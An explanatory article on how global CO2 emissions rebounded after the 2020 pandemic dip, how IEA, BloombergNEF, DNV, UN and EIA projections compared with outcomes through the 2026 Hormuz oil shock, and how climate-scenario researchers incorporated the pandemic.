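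World GDP grew 5.9% in 2021 and CO2 emissions grew about 6%, according to IEA data, so CO2 per unit of GDP did not improve. The agency compared this with 2010, when emissions had also grown at least as fast as the economy. China's energy use per unit of GDP improved by only 1% a year between 2019 and 2021, compared with 3.7% a year in the decade before. It had improved at a similarly slow rate, 1.2% a year, during the stimulus years of 2008 to 2010.

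Countries' emissions diverged, as they had after the financial crisis. Compounding the annual changes reported by Davis and colleagues shows that China's emissions in 2021 were almost 7% above their 2019 level, while US emissions were almost 4% below theirs. Brazil's emissions were 8.2% above their 2019 level, Russia's 3.0% and India's 0.7%. The IEA reports that the EU's emissions were 2.4% below their 2019 level, although economic output in the advanced economies had fully recovered.

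The IEA took this as a sign of lasting structural decline in rich countries. That is plausible, since US and European emissions were already falling before the pandemic. But aviation and road travel had not yet recovered, and one year of data is not enough to separate the two causes. Many poorer countries had recovered least. Davis and colleagues suggest that without these countries, global emissions would probably have passed their 2019 level in 2021.

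### A record in 2021 or in 2022

In the Global Carbon Budget, emissions in 2021 were still 0.22 Gt below their 2019 level and reached a new record in 2022. The IEA estimates that emissions had already reached a record 36.3 Gt in 2021, 0.18 Gt above 2019.

Differences in coverage don't explain much of the gap between the IEA and Global Carbon Project series. With this edition, the IEA began to include industrial processes such as cement making, which brought its coverage closer to the Global Carbon Project's. And if one series left out some sources, the gap should stay about the same from year to year, but it went from about 1.0 Gt in 2019 and 0.9 Gt in 2020 to 0.6 Gt in 2021.

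The IEA and the Global Carbon Budget both put the 2020 fall at about 1.9 Gt, but the IEA reported a rebound of almost 2.1 Gt in 2021 and the Global Carbon Budget one of 1.7 Gt. Part of the difference probably comes from the coal figures. The IEA put coal emissions in 2021 at an all-time high, almost 0.2 Gt above their 2014 peak, whereas Jackson and colleagues put them 0.8% below it. The IEA's figure may also differ because it was an early estimate, made before some countries had reported the last months of the year, though Carbon Monitor's estimate, also early, put 2021 emissions about 1% below those of 2019.

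The IEA's 2021 total is 0.5% above its 2019 figure, and the Global Carbon Budget's is 0.6% below. These differences are too small to settle whether emissions in 2021 were above or below their 2019 level. The safest reading is that emissions were back at about that level within two years of the outbreak, even though much of the world's air traffic had not yet returned.

Jackson and colleagues warned that emissions could rise further in 2022 because transport had not fully recovered. Emissions rose 1.8% that year to 37.5 Gt, 1.2% above the 2019 level. In early 2022, Davis and colleagues asked whether the rebound was the start of renewed growth or a last spike before a long decline, and thought the coming year should show which. Emissions set further records in 2023 and 2024.

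## Energy outlooks from 2020 to 2026

When the IEA published *World Energy Outlook 2020* in October 2020, most estimates still put that year's fall in emissions at about 7%. The agency modelled the policies of the time under both a short pandemic and a long one, and in both cases expected emissions to rebound much more slowly than after the financial crisis. The forecasters BloombergNEF and DNV went further and concluded that emissions had peaked in 2019, but by 2022 emissions were above their 2019 level.

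### A short pandemic and a long one

In the Stated Policies Scenario, the IEA's central case, governments bring the virus under control during 2021, while in the Delayed Recovery Scenario outbreaks and lockdowns continue. Most of the entries below come from the IEA's *A tale of two capacities* (2020), a summary of the outlook's main findings.

| | Stated Policies | Delayed Recovery |
|---|---|---|
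| GDP back at pre-crisis level | 2021 | 2023 |
| Energy demand back at pre-crisis level | early 2023 | 2025 |
| Coal use | never regains earlier level | lower still |
| CO2 emissions | above 2019 level from 2027, 36 Gt in 2030 | flatten below 2019 level |

Even the short pandemic leaves the world economy 5% smaller in 2025 than on its pre-crisis path. The long pandemic described in the IEA's *The pandemic continues, the recession deepens* does much more damage. Unemployed workers lose skills, bankrupt companies leave buildings and machines unused, and by 2030 the economy is nearly 10% smaller than in the Stated Policies Scenario.

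The lower emissions in the Delayed Recovery Scenario come from lower output. Each unit of GDP produces more CO2 than in the Stated Policies Scenario, because companies and households buy less new equipment. People keep their old cars longer and at first avoid public transport for fear of infection. Investors spend about 10% less on fossil fuels but do not move the money into clean energy. The IEA calculated that the economy would lose nearly $6,000 of output for every tonne of CO2 avoided.

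In the Stated Policies Scenario, emissions start 7% below their 2019 level and return to it after seven years, growing by an average of about 1% a year, close to the pace of the 2010s. The IEA had in effect projected a level shift, in which emissions grow at about their earlier rate from a lower starting point.

This scenario overestimated the fall in emissions in 2020, which was a little over 5% in both the IEA's later statistics and the Global Carbon Budget. With that smaller fall and the same 1% annual growth, emissions would have returned to their 2019 level around 2025. They actually returned to it about three years sooner because they rose 4.9% in 2021 alone.

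The scenario's 36 Gt for 2030 includes emissions from industrial processes. Counting the same sources, the IEA later estimated emissions at 36.3 Gt in 2021 and 37.8 Gt in 2024. It also raised its figure for 2019, so comparing percentage changes since 2019 is fairer than comparing tonnes. The scenario projected 2024 emissions below their 2019 level, but the Global Carbon Budget put them 4% above it.

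The Delayed Recovery Scenario is harder to judge because it projected flat emissions only if there was a long recession, which never happened. The actual rise in emissions therefore doesn't refute it.

### The coal rebound that the IEA did not expect

GDP roughly followed the path assumed in the Stated Policies Scenario, including the timing of its return to the pre-crisis level. It shrank by about 3% in 2020 and grew 5.9% in 2021. Energy demand recovered more than a year earlier than the scenario projected. BP's statistical review put demand in 2021 at 1.3% above its 2019 level.

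The more serious error was in the coal forecast. The IEA estimated that coal use would drop 7% in 2020, and in its Stated Policies Scenario coal use never returned to its earlier level. The agency expected renewables to meet 90% of the growth in electricity demand over the following two decades. If clean sources meet nearly all new demand, there is little need to restart the coal plants that stood idle in 2020.

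The 90% figure was an average over twenty years. In 2021 renewables met only 36% of the growth in electricity use, and power companies met most of the rest by running existing fossil fuel plants more. Coal emissions had fallen only 4% in 2020, and coal use rose to new highs in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

Coal emitted about 15 Gt of CO2 in 2019. By a rough calculation, if coal emissions had settled 7% lower, at about 14 Gt, total emissions in 2024 would have been nearly 2 Gt lower than they were and would have stayed below their 2019 level. The error in projecting coal emissions is therefore enough on its own to explain why the projected lasting fall in total emissions did not occur.

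The Global Carbon Project had made a similar mistake in 2009, when most of its error came from assuming that CO2 per unit of GDP would keep falling at the usual rate. In 2020 the IEA's model was far more detailed, with separate fuels, sectors and countries, but it still underestimated how much coal the recovery would use. Even with a perfect GDP forecast, the error would have been nearly the same.

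According to the IEA, 2019 would be the definitive peak year for emissions only if governments and companies invested heavily in clean energy, as they do in its Sustainable Development Scenario. It did not present a lasting peak as the likely result of existing policies. Emissions in the Sustainable Development Scenario are nearly 10 Gt lower in 2030 than under stated policies.

### The supposed peak of 2019

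BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, did expect a peak without such an effort. In the main scenario of its *New Energy Outlook 2020*, emissions from burning fuel fall about 8% in 2020 and rise again as the economy recovers, but never return to their 2019 level. From 2027 they decline by 0.7% a year.

DNV, a Norwegian certification company then called DNV GL, came to the same conclusion in its *Energy Transition Outlook 2020*. It thought oil use had probably also peaked in 2019, and that the pandemic would leave world energy demand in 2050 about 8% lower than it had previously forecast.

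These claims were less reckless than they look now, because emissions had barely grown in 2019 and many forecasters already expected a peak within a decade or so. When the underlying trend is almost flat, a modest but lasting reduction is enough to keep emissions below their old peak permanently. For example, suppose emissions are 100 and a forecaster expects them to rise to 103 over ten years and then decline. If a shock permanently lowers that path by 4%, emissions later reach only about 99, and the year before the shock becomes the peak.

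The conclusion holds only if the loss is permanent. If emissions recover three-quarters of the loss, the later maximum in this example is 102 and the peak moves ten years into the future. A small error about the recovery thus produces a large error in the peak year, which is the result newspapers report.

Emissions passed their 2019 level in 2022. BloombergNEF's claim covered only fuel combustion, but it was wrong even for those emissions. Total emissions rose by about 1.5 Gt between 2019 and 2024. Cement and the other non-combustion sources emitted only 1.9 Gt in 2024, so they would have had to grow almost fivefold in five years to account for the increase.

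In its 2024 outlook, DNV again announced a peak in emissions, this time for 2024. According to the 2025 edition of the Global Carbon Budget, emissions rose from 37.8 Gt in 2024 to 38.1 Gt in 2025.

### The revised projections of the UN and the EIA

The UN Environment Programme was more cautious in its *Emissions Gap Report 2020*, which compares governments' policies with the cuts needed to limit warming. The report covers all greenhouse gases, measured in tonnes of CO2 equivalent, which weights each gas by its warming effect. The programme estimated that the economic slowdown would make emissions in 2030 about 2 to 4 Gt lower than it had projected under pre-pandemic policies.

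That estimate assumed a level shift, meaning a short dip followed by growth at the earlier rates. In another scenario, where governments weakened their climate policies during the recovery, emissions in 2030 might be only 1.5 Gt lower, or even 1 Gt higher, than in the earlier projection.

The UN has since changed its estimates of land-use emissions and the weights it gives to other gases, so its totals from 2020 are hard to compare with recent ones. The size of the pandemic effect is easier to check in fossil CO2 emissions, which were 38.6 Gt in 2024, about 0.8 Gt below the 39.4 Gt they would have reached if they had kept growing at their 2010–2019 average of 1.2% a year.

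Later events, such as the fast growth of solar power and the European gas crisis, must also account for some of that 0.8 Gt. The comparison is inexact because the UN's range applies to 2030 and to all greenhouse gases. Even so, a lasting effect of 2 Gt looks too large, and 4 Gt much too large. The paper's scenario with weaker climate policies came closer.

The EIA published its first full world outlook after the outbreak in October 2021, when the rebound was well under way. In the Reference case of its *International Energy Outlook 2021*, emissions grow until 2050, so the agency did not treat the pandemic as the start of a decline. The later records up to 2025 are consistent with that view, although it is much too early to test the projection for 2050.

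The EIA expected a slower recovery for the United States. The Reference case of its *Annual Energy Outlook 2021* projected that US energy use would not return to its 2019 level until 2029. This projection has held up better than most world projections of the time. A lasting fall was a sound forecast for a rich country with declining coal use, but not for the world as a whole. US emissions in 2021 were almost 4% below 2019, and the Global Carbon Project expects them to fall another 1.3% in 2026.

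### The forecast for 2021

By April 2021 the IEA had largely abandoned the idea that coal would not recover. It forecast that coal demand would grow 4.5% that year, pass its 2019 level and approach its 2014 peak. It expected energy-related emissions to rise by 1.5 Gt, the largest increase since 2010, but stay slightly below their 2019 level.

The agency later put the increase at almost 2.1 Gt. That figure includes emissions from industrial processes, which the April forecast excluded. These emissions are about 2 Gt a year, so even 5% growth would have added only 0.1 Gt. Without them, the forecast was still about 0.5 Gt too low.

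Gas prices account for perhaps a quarter of the error. They rose sharply in the second half of the year, which few people could have foreseen in April, and the IEA estimated that the resulting switch to coal in power stations added well over 0.1 Gt of CO2.

The same forecast was only about 0.2 Gt below the 1.7 Gt rise in emissions reported in the Global Carbon Budget. It remains unclear which series is more accurate, and therefore how large the IEA's error was.

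### Peaks in the outlooks of 2022 to 2025

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 caused another energy shock. In *World Energy Outlook 2022*, the IEA projected for the first time that demand for all three fossil fuels (coal, oil and gas) would peak or level off under governments' existing policies. In this Stated Policies Scenario, CO2 emissions peak at about 37 Gt in 2025.

Two years later the IEA put actual emissions at 37.8 Gt. The projected level was therefore too low, but the projected peak year may still turn out to be right. Misjudging how much CO2 the world emits before the peak matters more for the climate than getting the peak year wrong.

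By the 2025 edition, the expected peak in fossil-fuel use had become less definite. Carbon Brief's *IEA* reports that fossil-fuel use peaks before 2030 in the Stated Policies Scenario, but the agency also revived the Current Policies Scenario and discussed it first. That scenario includes only policies that governments have already adopted and assumes that they abandon their other plans.

This scenario returned after some US Republicans had complained that the IEA discouraged investment in fossil fuels by projecting that demand for them would soon peak. In the Stated Policies Scenario, warming by 2100 was 2.5°C, up from 2.4°C in the 2024 edition.

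### The oil shock of 2026

After American and Israeli strikes in February 2026, Iran began blockading the Strait of Hormuz and attacking tankers there, according to CNA's *Mideast crisis ‘largest threat’ to energy security ever* (2026). About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through the strait. The IEA estimated that the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil supply and 60 billion cubic metres of gas by November, according to *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

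Forecasters revised their figures for 2026 several times as the Hormuz crisis went on. *Global fossil-fuel emissions set to fall in 2026 amid Hormuz crisis* (Evans, 2026) combines the IEA's latest forecasts for the three fossil fuels. The next table compares them with the agency's pre-crisis forecasts and the Global Carbon Project's November projection. The first two percentage columns refer to fuel demand and the last to emissions.

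| | Emissions in 2024, GtCO2 | IEA, before the crisis | IEA, July to September | Global Carbon Project, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 15.8 | slight fall | +1.2% | +0.6% |
| Oil | 12.5 | +0.9% | −2.4% | −1.9% |
| Gas | 8.0 | +2.0% | −0.6% | −0.3% |
| Total emissions | | about +0.7% | about −0.5% | −0.4% |

The +0.7% is calculated from the IEA's early forecasts, with each fuel weighted by its 2024 emissions and coal held flat. It gives a rough counterfactual level for 2026. Emissions are a little over 1%, or about 0.4 Gt, below that level, although they have fallen by only 0.4% since 2025. The year-on-year change understates the effect of the shock because forecasters had expected growth.

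Oil forecasts have changed most. In January the IEA expected the world to use 930,000 more barrels a day in 2026 than in 2025, but by September it expected 2.5 million fewer. By then it also expected oil flows to recover only in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S.-Iran Escalation to Delay Oil Flow Recovery Into Next Year, IEA Says* (2026). It lowered its demand forecast again in October, according to ABC News' *Energy agency lowers world oil demand forecast for the year* (2026).

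Oil emissions are falling less than oil demand, probably because much of the drop in demand is for oil used as a raw material for plastics and chemicals. Most of the carbon in that oil would have ended up in the products instead of the air.

A fall of 2.5 million barrels a day adds up to about 0.9 billion barrels over a year, a third of the supply the Gulf had lost by November. Other producers and stored oil must have replaced most of the lost supply. This limited the first-year fall in emissions, but it also means countries will need to refill their stocks.

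### Coal, the weather and the uneven fall

The world temporarily lost nearly 20% of its supply of liquefied natural gas, and high gas prices led power companies in several Asian and European countries to switch from gas to coal, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. But few countries have enough spare coal plants to do this on a large scale.

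Evans attributes much of the increase in coal use to other causes. A strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, raised demand for cooling and reduced hydropower, and a growing share of the wind and solar power available to China's grids went unused. The war lowered emissions from oil while the weather raised those from coal, and both effects could fade in 2027.

The Global Carbon Project projects the following changes for 2026:

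| | Change in fossil CO2 emissions |
|---|---|
| China | −0.9% |
| United States | −1.3% |
| European Union | −1.5% |
| Japan | −1% |
| India | +4.4% |
| Rest of the world | −0.7% |

China emits 32% of the world total, so its 0.9% fall comes to about 0.11 Gt, compared with a global fall of about 0.15 Gt. China's fall comes mainly from oil, since its coal emissions are rising by 0.3%.

US emissions fell in 2026 mainly because coal use returned to normal. Utilities had burned unusually large amounts of coal in 2025 because gas was expensive and the weather was cold. The drop in coal use would probably have lowered US emissions even without the war in the Gulf. India's emissions are growing faster than their ten-year average of 3.5% a year.

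The projected fall is also small compared with the projection's range of −1.5% to +0.6%, so final statistics could still show a slight rise.

### How World Energy Outlook 2026 treats the shock

Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, told Reuters that "the energy world will never be the same again". Yet Evans (2026) reports in *IEA* that the agency's main scenarios changed little from the previous year.

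Part of the reason is that the Current Policies and Stated Policies Scenarios include only measures that governments have already adopted or firmly developed. In the first months of a crisis, most governments have not yet decided on their long-term response. That response therefore appears in a separate projection, the Additional Response Case, in which concern about energy security leads countries to electrify faster, save energy and import less fuel.

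The Jerusalem Post reports that in this case the world uses 97 million barrels of oil a day in 2035, compared with just over 101 million in the Stated Policies Scenario. Electric vehicles alone displace more than 11 million barrels a day. Gas demand is more than 300 billion cubic metres lower than under stated policies. By 2050, oil use falls to 85 million barrels a day.

As a rough conversion, the oil difference equals about 0.5 Gt of CO2 a year, at the present average of about 0.12 Gt a year for each million barrels a day. Burning a billion cubic metres of gas releases about 1.9 million tonnes of CO2, so the gas difference equals nearly 0.6 Gt a year. Together they come to about 1.1 Gt a year, around 3% of present emissions, before subtracting what power plants emit to supply the extra electricity.

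That is about seven times the 0.15 Gt fall projected for 2026. The first-year dip could be a small part of the total effect, as it was after the 1973 oil crisis.

How much of this response happens depends on how long the disruption lasts. According to the headline of the IEA's press release *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026), the shock's "duration will determine the scale of the change". As with earlier oil shocks, people have little reason to replace working equipment if the disruption is short, but importing countries have time to build power plants, grids and charging points if it is long.

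According to *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026), Headwaters Wire's summary of the release, prolonged danger to shipping would reduce the amount of oil that needs to pass through the strait from 20 million barrels a day before the crisis to 8.5 million in 2030 and less than 2 million in 2035.

The Additional Response Case lowers world oil demand by only 4.4 million barrels a day compared with stated policies, far less than this drop of 18 million barrels a day. Much of the remaining oil would have to travel by other routes or come from other producers, and oil delivered by pipeline causes the same emissions when burned. The Middle East would remain the world's largest oil exporter even in this case.

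The IEA handled this shock differently from the earlier ones. In 2009 and 2020 it included a lasting fall in its central scenario, and both times the rebound soon showed that this was wrong. In 2026 it left the central scenario almost unchanged and presented the possible lasting effect separately. This avoids an overreaction in the main projection, but users have to decide for themselves how likely the lasting effect is. Birol said that none of the scenarios "are forecasts".

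### Whether 2025 was the peak

According to Evans, global CO2 emissions "might have peaked in 2025" in the new outlook. Of the three projections, the Current Policies Scenario supports that possibility least, because it assumes that governments drop the measures they have not yet adopted.

In the Stated Policies Scenario, oil use in 2035 is still about as high as today, so a lasting decline in emissions would have to come mainly from coal. There is some reason to doubt the IEA's coal forecasts. In December 2025 the agency forecast a slight fall in coal demand for 2026, but nine months later it expected a rise of 1.2%.

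The Additional Response Case makes a 2025 peak more likely by cutting oil and gas use as well. But most of its effect comes in the 2030s, when new vehicles and heating systems have replaced the old ones. A recovery in oil use in 2027 or 2028 could still push emissions above their 2025 level before then.

Glen Peters's objection, that a one-year fall in emissions is not a peak without structural change, applies here. The main evidence for structural change comes from a November 2026 study in *Nature Climate Change*, in which Corinne Le Quéré's team estimated that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles offset about two-thirds of demand-driven emissions growth.

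Suppose, for example, that rising demand would add 1.5% to emissions each year, but clean technologies cancel 1 percentage point of that, so emissions grow by 0.5%. For emissions to peak, the yearly gains from clean technologies would have to be 50% larger, or demand would have to grow a third more slowly.

Emissions in this example still rise in every normal year and fall only when there is a disruption, such as a war that cuts oil supply. The 2026 figures fit this pattern. Forecasts from before the crisis implied growth of about 0.7%, but the crisis turned that growth into a small fall.

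Le Quéré is more optimistic than Peters and thinks that a further acceleration of clean technologies could make global emissions start falling within a few years. The two views are compatible, since an increase by half is plausible for industries that have grown as quickly as solar power and electric vehicles. That increase also depends heavily on China, which accounts for half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles avoid worldwide.

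Emissions may therefore have peaked in 2025, but the fall in 2026 adds little evidence that they did. Growth of only 0.4% in 2027, a third of the average annual rate in the 2010s, would take emissions past their 2025 level.

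## How the pandemic entered long-run climate scenarios

The IEA could correct its pandemic figures in the next year's outlook, but climate researchers keep the same set of emissions scenarios for years because climate simulations take so long to prepare and run. These scenarios run to 2100, and the set in use in 2020 predated the pandemic. Researchers had to work out whether it was still usable, and how to put one abnormal year into models that often report emissions only every five or ten years.

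### Time steps, base years and harmonisation

Long-run emissions scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and land use together. Climate models need emissions for every year, so climate modellers interpolate linearly between the years for which the integrated models have output.

Lamboll, Jones and colleagues (2021) explain in *Modifying emissions scenario projections to account for the effects of COVID-19* that drawing straight lines between the years a model reports works well for smooth trends but badly for 2020. Most integrated models report a value for 2020. If a modeller lowers only that value to match the lockdowns, the lines on both sides of it drop too, so the interpolated emissions start to fall before the virus existed and stay low for years after the lockdowns ended.

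Suppose a model reports emissions of 100 in 2015, 105 in 2020 and 110 in 2025, and the years between are filled in by linear interpolation. Lowering the 2020 value by 5 then also lowers 2019 and 2021 by 4, 2018 and 2022 by 3, and so on. The scenario loses 25 units in total instead of 5. With ten-year steps it would lose 50. Lamboll and colleagues avoided this by adding separate values for 2019, 2021 and 2023.

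The base year, in which a scenario starts from observed emissions, causes a second problem. Harmonisation adjusts the model's figures to match observed emissions in that year. The next table shows what emissions would be if they grew 1% a year from each of three base years, starting from the Global Carbon Budget's totals.

| Base year | Emissions that year, GtCO2 | Projected for 2024 | Projected for 2030 |
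|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 37.1 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| 2020 | 35.2 | 36.6 | 38.8 |
| 2021 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 40.3 |

Actual emissions in 2024 were 38.6 Gt. For that year, the path from 2019 is 0.4 Gt too high and the path from 2021 is 0.6 Gt too low, but the path from 2020 is 2 Gt too low. Total emissions between 2021 and 2030 are also 24 Gt lower in the path from 2020 than in the path from 2019, although actual emissions fell by only 1.9 Gt in 2020.

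The method of harmonisation also affects projected cumulative emissions. If a model expected 37.5 Gt in 2020 and the observed figure is 35.2 Gt, the modeller has to remove the 2.3 Gt gap. Subtracting 2.3 Gt from every later year treats the pandemic as a permanent level shift and removes 184 Gt of CO2 by 2100. Letting the gap shrink steadily to zero by 2050 treats it as a temporary dip that fades very slowly and removes about 33 Gt. A modeller can choose between these methods for technical reasons, without any evidence about how the recovery will go.

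### Why a short dip hardly changes warming

Warming depends on the total CO2 emitted over many years. Friedlingstein and colleagues estimate that each additional 180 Gt causes about 0.1°C of warming. At that rate, the 1.9 Gt fall in 2020 avoided about 0.001°C, while the permanent subtraction in the example above would lower projected warming by about 0.1°C.

In *Current and future global climate impacts resulting from COVID-19* (2020), Forster, Forster and colleagues made an early estimate of the pandemic's effect on temperature. They used mainly Google's data on people's movements to estimate how far emissions of CO2 and nine other pollutants had fallen in 123 countries. They then fed the results into FaIR, a simple climate model that calculates the global average temperature.

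The "two-year blip" scenario was deliberately pessimistic about the lockdowns. It assumed that two-thirds of the April 2020 reduction in emissions would last until the end of 2021 and that emissions would return to their earlier path during 2022. Even so, the projected global temperature in 2030 was only 0.01°C (±0.005°C) lower than without the pandemic.

A rough check supports this result. Forster and colleagues estimated that CO2 emissions fell by about a quarter in April, so their assumptions remove around 14 Gt in total, which corresponds to 0.008°C. Actual emissions in 2020 and 2021 were together about 3.5 Gt below the trend of the 2010s, so the effect of those two years was probably nearer 0.002°C.

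Other pollutants had larger effects at first, but these roughly cancelled out. Cars emitted less nitrogen oxide, which helps form ozone, a greenhouse gas, and the drop cooled the planet slightly. Factories and power stations emitted about 20% less sulphur dioxide, which forms particles that reflect sunlight, and that drop warmed it.

### How a different recovery could matter

Forster and colleagues also modelled three recoveries in which governments change how they invest. The baseline assumes that countries meet the 2030 pledges they had made under the Paris Agreement and do not strengthen their policies afterwards. The investment figures show changes in investment as a share of GDP.

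| | Low-carbon investment | Fossil-fuel investment | Emissions in 2030 compared with baseline | Warming avoided by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil-fuelled recovery | −0.8% | +1% | +10% | none |
| Moderate green stimulus | +0.8% | −0.3% | about −35% | about 0.2°C |
| Strong green stimulus | +1.2% | −0.4% | about −52% | about 0.3°C |

In the strong green stimulus scenario, global CO2 emissions reach net zero by 2050, and warming has a 55% chance of staying below 1.5°C. In both the two-year blip and fossil-fuelled recovery scenarios, warming is more than 80% likely to exceed 2°C by 2050.

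The avoided 0.3°C comes almost entirely from three decades of lower emissions, not from the lockdowns. The same investment would have had much the same effect without a pandemic. COVID-19 mattered because governments were about to spend very large sums to revive their economies, partly on power stations, roads and railways that would last for decades.

### Tests in full climate models

FaIR can't simulate regional weather, where a sudden drop in air pollution might have had a clearer effect. Lamboll and colleagues therefore wrote the protocol for CovidMIP, a project in which research groups run the same experiment on their own Earth system models. These models simulate the atmosphere, oceans and land in detail.

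The protocol's baseline without the pandemic is SSP2-4.5, a middle-of-the-road scenario that many groups had already run. The researchers reduced its emissions month by month, using estimates for each country and sector. They kept the four paths from Forster and colleagues and added a fifth, a four-year blip.

The recovery paths are identical until 2023. The older scenarios diverged after 2015, so estimating the recovery's effect by comparing a low-emission one with a high-emission one would have wrongly included cuts modelled for the years before the pandemic.

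*The Climate Response to Emissions Reductions due to COVID-19* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) reported the first results, from twelve models and more than 300 runs. Many runs were needed because weather varies by chance, and averaging the runs makes a small effect easier to see.

All 11 models with data on particle pollution had less of it in 2020, especially over India and China. In southern and eastern Asia, about 0.7 watts more sunlight reached each square metre of ground.

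The temperature effect was too small to detect. Most models showed slight warming in that region, but it was always less than 0.1°C, and repeated runs of a single model typically differed by about 0.2°C. Worldwide, no model showed a significant change in temperature or rainfall in any year from 2020 to 2024.

Lamboll and colleagues had said in advance that if simulations with and without the lockdowns looked alike, researchers could keep using projections made before the pandemic. The simulations assumed a deeper and longer fall in emissions than the real one, which makes the null result more convincing.

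The two-year blip scenario assumes that emissions return to their old path. The experiment shows that the climate barely responds to a temporary dip in emissions, but it can't show whether the dip was temporary. If the pandemic had permanently slowed emissions growth, the old scenarios would have been wrong.

### Four ways that habits could have lasted

Energy demand could also have stayed lower because people kept some of their lockdown habits. In *Climate mitigation scenarios with persistent COVID-19 related energy demand changes*, Kikstra, Vinca and colleagues (2021) tested this with MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM, an integrated assessment model. They added yearly time steps from 2020 to 2025 so that the model could represent the shock and the recovery.

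They first estimated how much energy consumers and companies used in 2020 compared with a year without a pandemic. Transport used 20 exajoules less (17%) and industry 9 exajoules less (6%). Buildings used 5 exajoules more (3%), because people spent more time at home. Total demand was about 6% lower and CO2 emissions about 3 Gt lower. Actual 2020 emissions were 2.4 Gt below the trend of the 2010s, a somewhat smaller drop.

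The researchers then described four recoveries:

- Restore: travel, work and production return to their earlier patterns.
- Self-reliance: people still fear infection and drive instead of taking the bus. They set up home offices while companies keep their old ones, and countries duplicate foreign supply chains at home.
- Smart use: some remote working and online shopping continue, and people take fewer holidays abroad. Companies keep their office space.
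- Green push: remote working and video meetings replace many journeys, cities improve public transport and cycling routes, and companies give up offices and shops they no longer need.

The next table gives the main assumptions for 2025 compared with 2019. The building figures measure how much floor space people heat or cool, and for how long.

| | Self-reliance | Smart use | Green push |
|---|---|---|---|
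| Car use | +24% | +3% | −7% |
| Public transport | +3% | +6% | +23% by road, +31% by rail |
| Air travel | +11% | −4% | −17% |
| Use of homes | +12% | +9% | +11% |
| Use of other buildings | +9% | +2% | −8% |
| Industrial activity | +10% | +7% | +2% |

Remote working doesn't automatically save energy. Employees need heating and light at home, so if employers keep the same offices running, total energy use in buildings rises, as it does in the smart use scenario. In the green push scenario, smaller offices and shops cancel the extra demand from homes.

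### Effects on emissions and the cost of climate targets

All four recoveries use the same path for GDP, so the differences between them come from habits rather than from faster or slower economic growth. To calculate GDP in the year after the shock, Kikstra and colleagues used this formula:

GDP = last year's GDP × (1 + normal growth − persistence × last year's shock)

If normal growth is 3%, the shock was 6% and persistence is 0.2, the economy grows 1.8% in the following year. If persistence is negative, the economy grows faster than normal and makes up some of the loss. In the main scenarios, growth returns to its normal rate over four years, but GDP doesn't have to return to its old path, so any loss not recovered in the rebound remains as a level shift.

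Without new climate policies, the scenarios gave these results:

- Energy demand passes its 2019 level between 2021 and 2023.
- In 2025 it is 1 to 36 exajoules below the level expected without a pandemic.
- CO2 emissions return to their earlier level between 2023 and 2033.
- By 2030, the world has emitted 14 to 45 Gt less CO2 in total.

By the 180 Gt rule, the largest of these savings avoids about 0.025°C of warming. Most of the difference between the scenarios comes from transport. In 2025 the green push scenario saves as much transport energy as cutting the world's passenger travel by 12%, or electrifying about a third of private road transport. A fast recovery in GDP could more than cancel the emissions savings from changed habits.

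Kikstra and colleagues then reran the scenarios with a limit on total emissions consistent with 1.5°C of warming. In these runs, the carbon price is the charge per tonne of emissions needed to make companies and households cut enough to stay within the limit. If they already use less energy, they can avoid some of the most expensive cuts.

| Extra cost to 2030 compared with the green push | Restore | Self-reliance |
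|---|---|---|
| Carbon costs | +19% | +15% |
| Investment in energy supply | +9% ($1.8 trillion) | +18% ($3.5 trillion) |

According to the paper's summary, a low-demand recovery lowers carbon prices by 19%. In the detailed results, however, costs are 19% higher in the restore scenario than in the green push, so moving from restore to the green push lowers them by 16%. These costs are the carbon price multiplied by emissions, so part of the saving comes from lower emissions.

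These savings are useful but small compared with the total change required. In all the 1.5°C scenarios, wind and solar power have to supply 49% to 54% of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 8% in 2019. The choice of recovery changes the required share by about 5 percentage points.

### The recovery that followed

The green push did not happen on a scale visible in global emissions. Fossil CO2 emissions passed their 2019 level in 2022, a year before the earliest date in any of the four scenarios. The comparison is slightly inexact because the scenarios also include land-use emissions.

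From 2020 to 2024, the world emitted about 6 Gt less fossil CO2 than it would have if emissions had kept growing at their 2010s rate. If emissions stay 0.8 Gt below that trend each year, the total reduction will reach about 11 Gt by 2030, which is below the range of 14 to 45 Gt that Kikstra and colleagues gave.

Air travel recovered late but strongly. In 2021, a lasting reduction still looked plausible. For 2025, Friedlingstein and colleagues expected emissions from international flights to grow 6.7%, faster than emissions from any large economy they list.

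Coal use also rose to new records, although it never regained its earlier level in any of the 1.5°C scenarios. Those scenarios assumed strict climate policies that governments did not adopt, so the difference mainly reflects policy rather than a mistaken forecast about habits.

Of the four scenarios, Restore is therefore the closest to what happened. Some habits probably lasted, since many office workers still work partly from home. But their effect can't be isolated in global totals, and growth elsewhere was large enough to hide it.

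### Pre-pandemic scenarios in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, published most of its Sixth Assessment in 2021 and 2022, but the assessment relied largely on scenarios from before the pandemic. The main climate simulations came from CMIP6, the sixth round of an international comparison of climate models. Its scenarios used observed emissions only up to 2015, so the simulations used projected emissions for 2020 that did not include the pandemic's effect.

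According to Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, the IPCC's 2021 report on climate science drew directly on the simulations. For the 2022 report on cutting emissions, researchers used the simulations to calibrate simple climate models, then sorted a much larger collection of scenarios by how much warming each would cause.

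The 2022 report measured future cuts against 2019, the last year before the pandemic. In its scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 are typically 43% below their 2019 level. The same 2030 level would be only 40% below that of a year with emissions 5% lower than in 2019, so a pandemic-year baseline would have made the remaining task look smaller.

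The first CovidMIP results support the IPCC's decision to keep using the older climate simulations. A more serious problem was that many low-emission scenarios assumed emissions would start falling steeply around 2020 and continue to fall. Emissions fell that year but then rebounded.

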